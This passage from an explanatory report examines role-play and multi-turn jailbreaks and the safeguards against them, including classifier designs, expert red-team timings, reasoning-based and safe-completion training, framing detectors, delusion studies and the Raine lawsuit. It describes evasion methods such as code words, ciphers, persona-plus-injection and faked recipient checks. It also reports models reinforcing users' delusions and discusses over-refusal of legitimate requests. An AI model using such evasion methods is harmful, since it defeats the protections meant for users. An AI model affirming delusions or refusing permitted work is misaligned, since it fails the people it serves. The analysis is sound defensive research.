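| Messages imitating system data | 1 of 2,184 | 112 of 2,183 |
| Claims of authority | 5 of 18,885 | 13 of 17,666 |
| Direct requests for a transfer | 1 of 13,188 | 3 of 12,730 |
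| Emotional manipulation | 0 of 1,162 | 0 of 1,134 |
| All other types | 3 of 3,905 | 2 of 3,805 |

One type of attack accounted for nearly the whole gain. Most of its successes trace back to 103 attempts in eight contest sessions, in which the attacker made it look as though the agent had already checked the recipient. These attempts worked on seven of the 14 models. Excluding that type of attack, the last message alone succeeded in 9 of 37,140 tests and the full sequence in 18 of 35,335. Emotional manipulation never succeeded in either form.

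The last message of a staged attack can depend on the earlier ones, so sending it alone is a weaker attack than a prompt written to stand on its own. This should have exaggerated the benefit of the full sequence, which makes the small difference for other types of attack more striking. But so few attacks of those types worked that a modest benefit would be hard to detect. The replays also used fixed messages, so the attackers could not adapt to each new model. The results concern forbidden payments and may not apply to harmful text. Uchibeke also works for the company that makes the payment check the study was designed to test.

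Uchibeke cites both *MT-JailBench* and *MultiBreak* as showing that multi-turn attacks outperform single-turn ones. Only *MultiBreak* makes that comparison, and its larger gains depend partly on how the researchers selected the conversations. The contest results suggest that a few similar attacks can produce an average gain, so a higher overall success rate for multi-turn attacks does not mean that adding turns would help a typical role-play prompt or emotional appeal.

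The content of earlier messages probably matters more than their number. Yu and colleagues briefly tested a participant's suggestion to move gradually from a harmless question to the fake news request, and the model stopped cooperating partway through. In Meincke and colleagues' larger persuasion experiment, models complied far more often after answering a milder request, but in Jordan's study they complied less often after answering a harmless factual question.

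## What safeguards do to a reframed request, and what they cost sincere users

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a thriller scene in which a chemist teaches an apprentice to make a nerve agent, with every step accurate. The user could be a novelist who cares about realism or someone who wants the recipe. Both would type the same words, and the company running the chatbot cannot see what either intends.

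### Four checks on one request

In a well-protected product, this request can meet four safeguards. First, an input classifier, a separate model trained to recognise dangerous requests, screens the prompt. The chat model then either refuses or begins to write. An output classifier checks the text as it appears and can stop it partway. Later, the company can review the account and investigate if the user's requests keep setting off the classifiers.

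The fictional scene mainly affects the first two checks. It makes the prompt look like a request for fiction, and role-play can stop a model from refusing even when its activations still register the harm. Activation capping, which limits how far a persona can move a model, would also act at the second check.

The output classifier has a more definite target, because a harmful answer has to contain the harmful content to be useful, however the request was framed. If the chemist's lines include ingredients, quantities and conditions that a reader could follow, the scene contains the recipe, no matter who speaks them. A scene without those details may still be good fiction, but the jailbreak has failed.

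Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the input classifier misses 40 per cent of such prompts, the model answers half of those that reach it, and the output classifier misses 5 per cent of the harmful answers. Without the output classifier, 20 per cent of attempts succeed. With it, the rate is

0.40 × 0.50 × 0.05 = 1%

This assumes that the checks fail independently, which is optimistic because a scene that makes a request look innocent to one model may well do the same to another.

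### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

The most detailed public evidence on such checks comes from Anthropic. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an input classifier and an output classifier trained from a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. The list allows recipes for mustard, for instance, but not for mustard gas. Anthropic used Claude to generate training examples from the list, then translated some and rewrote others in the style of known jailbreaks, so the training data included the same prohibited content in many framings.

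Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86 per cent of the time without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent of the time with them. The classifiers required 23.7 per cent more computation and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That was about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, an increase too small to rule out chance.

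People did better than the machine-written prompts. In a week-long public demonstration in February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four got all eight, and Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Role-play scenarios, often placed in the system prompt, were among the most successful strategies, along with ciphers, substitute words and prompt injection. Role-play can evidently still work despite an output check, though Anthropic does not report how often it worked on its own.

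The demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in a real product it could have updated them after the first success.

### The 2026 successor

The first output classifier read the answer without the prompt, so attackers got the model to write in code words that only the prompt explained. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the prompt. This increased the compute needed for checking by half, so they put a check that uses less compute in front of it.

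In the final version, the cheap check is a linear probe. It uses the activations that the chat model computes anyway, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results:

probe score = *W* · *ψ* + *b*

Here *ψ* is the list of activations at one token, *W* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. A higher score means the exchange is more likely to be harmful. One odd word can produce a high score, so the researchers averaged scores over 16 consecutive tokens in training, and the deployed probe uses a similar running average.

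When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

During a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the second stage. Combining the two scores worked better than either alone, apparently because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

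The next table compares the four designs Cunningham and colleagues tested. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
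| Older design, rebuilt | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the older design added about 24 per cent to the cost of running a model, the final version adds slightly less than 1 per cent, which is consistent with the figure of roughly 1 per cent in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

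The gain in security is less certain because the counts are small. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities, so finding only one could be partly luck. The four designs also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards partway through.

Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05 per cent as an 87 per cent drop from the 0.38 per cent reported in 2025. But the drop is only about a third compared with the rebuilt older design, and the final version refused slightly more traffic than the two intermediate ones. All four rates are low, and they include requests that the system was right to block, so wrongful refusals must be rarer still. But an average over all traffic is a poor measure of how often refusals affect the people most likely to meet them. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the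 probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported a test of their 28 jailbreaks against Anthropic's deployed classifier. They applied each jailbreak to 25 harmful biology requests on three Claude models and counted how often the classifier let the exchange through. Most of the jailbreaks rarely got past it. Some complex ciphers did, but they reduced the model's ability by about a third. One jailbreak that combined a persona with prompt injection got past on 84 per cent of requests with two of the three models. Automated search found prompts that got through 92 to 100 per cent of the time.

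Most of the jailbreaks used ciphers, so the general result is weak evidence about role-play. The result also doesn't show that the classifier detected the jailbreaks from the answers, because it reads the prompt too and may have detected some from the prompt alone.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before and after release, measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological misuse. The experts took 10 minutes to jailbreak the first, using a weakness that was already public. They took more than seven hours to jailbreak the second and needed a new attack. Each system was measured only once, so the fortyfold increase is only a rough guide.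 AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

Protection also varies within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, put the time needed to jailbreak a model at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI says this is likely because some classifiers cover only one subject, and because subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to block without hindering ordinary users. AISI found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The effort a developer put into safeguards mattered much more.

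Safeguards also vary widely between developers. The research organisation FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacks found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

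These attacks recombined known techniques, and skilled people can develop more effective attacks. The security company Penligent writes in *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours, and that OpenAI then fixed the ones reported. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI developed one for the previous model, GPT-5.5, in six hours.

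A universal jailbreak is much harder to find than a prompt that gets one question answered, so the hours experts spent looking for one don't mean that every individual request is equally hard. But they do suggest that a role-play prompt copied from a forum has little chance of working on a subject these classifiers cover, and a much better chance on a subject they don't.

Time also matters because of the fourth check, monitoring. An attacker who works for seven hours will probably set off the classifiers many times, which gives the company a chance to notice the account. OpenAI has gone further with GPT-6 Astra, training the model so that its behaviour can change for users flagged as potentially high-risk. Monitoring doesn't stop a prompt that works the first time, and the company can't monitor a model running on the user's own computer. It can also wrongly flag the novelist, who may write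 about the same nerve agent for months.

### Reasoning about the policy first

Besides placing classifiers around the chat model, developers have changed how the model itself decides. In deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI introduced in 2024, developers teach the model the text of its safety policy and train it to reason about how the policy applies before it answers. This could help with role-play because the model can restate the request without its framing. For example, it can restate a request for a lesson for a fictional apprentice as a request for instructions for making a nerve agent.

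*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) is the source of a widely quoted figure for the benefit of reasoning. Young tested ten models with an automated attack, using 100 harmful requests. For each request, another model held up to six parallel conversations of up to five turns, choosing among tactics that included role-play, fiction and claims of research. The attack succeeded on 97 per cent of requests with Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, and on 42 per cent with Kimi K2 Thinking, a version that reasons at length before replying.

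The model that wrote the attacks also judged whether they had worked. When a separate safety classifier rechecked 500 conversations, its labels matched the original judge's on 78.8 per cent. In most of the other conversations, only the original judge had labelled the reply harmful. Both success rates may therefore be somewhat too high, but this is unlikely to explain a 55-point gap.

A bigger problem is that Young treats the two versions as one model with reasoning switched on or off, but Moonshot AI released them as separate models with different later training. Some of the improvement could come from that training. The attack succeeded on 96 per cent of requests with Cogito 2.1, which Young also lists as a reasoning model, so reasoning alone is evidently not enough to stop it.

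Other studies that Young cites give mixed results on whether reasoning makes models safer. One found that reasoning models became safer with their reasoning turned off, and an attack aimed at the visible reasoning cut refusals from 98 per cent to below 2 per cent. Models in role-play have also complied with requests after acknowledging the risk in their reasoning. Reasoning can help a model recognize what a framing disguises, but the model must also be trained to use that information in its answer.

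### Judging the answer instead of the purpose

Traditional refusal training teaches a model to sort requests into those it should answer fully and those it should decline. That puts great weight on the user's apparent purpose, which is what a framing changes. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI described a different approach, which it used to train GPT-5. The training scores the answer for both safety and helpfulness and multiplies the two:

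reward = helpfulness × safety

A detailed recipe for a weapon receives no reward, however helpful it is, because its safety score is zero. A flat refusal is safe but receives little. The best strategy is to help as much as possible without including the dangerous part. For the thriller, that could mean a tense scene with convincing fear, fumes and equipment but no procedure that would work. This gives the novelist most of what they need without giving the recipe to a user who wanted it.

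OpenAI reported that, in its own tests, this training made models safer on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, made the remaining failures less severe and increased helpfulness. The method depends on a grader that can tell usable instructions from technical-sounding fiction, and automated judges often get this wrong.

### Detecting the framing itself

Another approach looks for the framing directly. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, begin with a simple model of why framing works. Let *r* be the benefits of carrying out a task, *b* its penalties, and *ω* the weights that a framing *F* places on each consideration. The language model complies when

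*ω*(*F*) · (*r* − *b*) > *U*

where *U* is a learned threshold. The benefits and penalties belong to the task and stay the same. A framing that puts more weight on realism and less on danger can still push the total over the threshold. This is a hypothesis about how models behave, and the researchers did not measure these weights.

One study tried to separate a prompt's goal from its framing inside a model's activations. GPT-4.1 wrote some prompts that shared a goal but differed in framing, and others that shared a framing but differed in goal. Together with bare requests, these made 6,269 prompts. The researchers then trained a small network to turn a model's activations into two lists of numbers, one that stays similar when the goal is the same and one that stays similar when the framing is the same.

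The detector uses only the framing numbers. It learns their normal range from about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags any prompt that falls too far outside it. On eight small open models, the better version classified 74 to 94 per cent of prompts correctly, compared with 59 to 75 per cent for an existing detector.

The separation of framing from goal was incomplete. In Llama 3 8B, differences in framing explained 22 per cent of the variation in the framing numbers, and differences in goal explained 18 per cent. The detector may therefore respond partly to harmful goals, which would make it more accurate but less specific to framing.

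Farzam and colleagues' detector can recognise a suspicious framing around a goal it has never seen, which they count as an advantage. The same property would lead it to flag a harmless request in that framing. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of harmless prompts, so it flags about 5 per cent of them by design. If one prompt in a thousand is a jailbreak and the detector catches 90 per cent of those, it will flag about 55 harmless prompts for every jailbreak it catches. Writers and game players would probably send a large share of those harmless prompts, because their framings are unusual compared with everyday questions.

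A detector like this is better suited to selecting conversations for closer review than to refusing them. The first stage of Anthropic's system works this way, and it can send 5.5 per cent of traffic to a second check because being flagged at that stage does not harm the user.

### When distress comes with a story

A distressed tone can lead models to fail sincere users by refusing harmless requests or by answering with nothing but sympathy. When the distress is part of a delusion, some models instead go along with the story and stop offering help.

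*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 invented people, based on features of 40 reported cases in which chatbots had reinforced delusions. A language model played each person in 16-turn conversations, growing more distressed until it expressed thoughts of self-harm or of harming others. Each person had two versions, one with distress alone and one in which the same distress was part of a delusional belief, such as a belief in a spiritual mission or a conscious AI. Six models responded, and another model judged each reply.

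In the final, most dangerous phase, the small open model OLMo-3-7B directed the user towards professional or personal support in 37.2 per cent of its replies when there was no delusion and in 8.3 per cent when there was one. Two other small open models also offered support less often when a delusion was present, while GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B offered it more often.

The models that failed had detected the distress. When the researchers told models to assess it before replying, they rated it as moderate, the highest level available for distress, in at least 88 per cent of the delusional turns in that phase, close to the rate without a delusion. The models that failed still answered within the story, as a model does in a role-play jailbreak, even though nobody was attacking them.

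Accepting the story seems to have been the main problem. In the delusional conversations, longer runs of replies that accepted the user's premises correlated with less support (−0.44), but in those without a delusion, they correlated with slightly more (+0.26). Replies that validated the user's feelings correlated with less support in both versions, so they don't explain the difference.

Telling a model to assess the user's distress made its replies less harmful in ordinary conversations, but not in those involving a delusion. Telling it to look for delusional beliefs and then plan a response reduced how often it confirmed them. This only works if the model detects the delusion, and OLMo missed 80 per cent of delusional turns, while Llama 3.1 8B reported delusions in 62 per cent of the turns that had none.

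Aquilina and colleagues used only simulated users and measured what the models wrote, not effects on people. Still, the better results from the two commercial models show that a chatbot can take someone's distress seriously without accepting the story that comes with it.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave Adam information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. It also alleges that ChatGPT offered to discuss the subject for "writing or world-building", and so suggested the fictional purpose that made its safeguards easier to avoid.

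OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 response. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had got around its protections, violating the terms of use. Both accounts are the parties' claims, not court findings.

In OpenAI's account, the fictional framing was a way around the safeguards, much like any other jailbreak. If the Raines' allegation is correct, a vulnerable user learned from the product which explanation it would accept. Either way, a rule that accepts a stated fictional purpose at face value does not protect an at-risk user who says the question is for a story.

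### Refusing framings or refusing contents

Developers can make a model refuse requests based on suspicious framing or dangerous content. Refusing based on framing can stop an attack before the model writes anything harmful. It may also block an answer written in code words that would look innocent by itself.

The main argument against refusing requests because of their framing is over-refusal. Jailbreaks resemble ordinary prompts about games and stories, so any rule broad enough to stop them will also stop many legitimate requests. For example, an early version of Claude refused a harmless question when it appeared inside role-play prompts. A narrower rule is easy to avoid, because a user who is refused can change the persona or the scene.

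A safeguard that refuses specific content, whatever reason the user gives, doesn't have to guess the user's intent. It lets a novelist have the scene but not the recipe, so a new framing doesn't help an attacker much. It also blocks people with a good reason to want the information, such as toxicologists, who can't get it by explaining who they are. For nerve agents, this does little harm because few people need a working procedure from a chatbot. It does much more harm in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often need the same code.

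A content rule works less well when the harm depends on who is asking. Affirming a character's sense of destiny is harmless in a fantasy game but dangerous when the user believes the destiny is their own and has stopped taking their medication. A check on that sentence alone couldn't distinguish the two cases, so the model has to use the rest of the conversation, including any sign that the story is about the user.

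A model can use that context without refusing the whole request. If the request involves weapons, it can keep writing the scene and leave out the procedure. If the user seems to be in crisis, it can withhold information about methods, even if they say it is for a story, and still respond to their distress. A user who really is a novelist would miss a detail and get an offer of support they didn't need.
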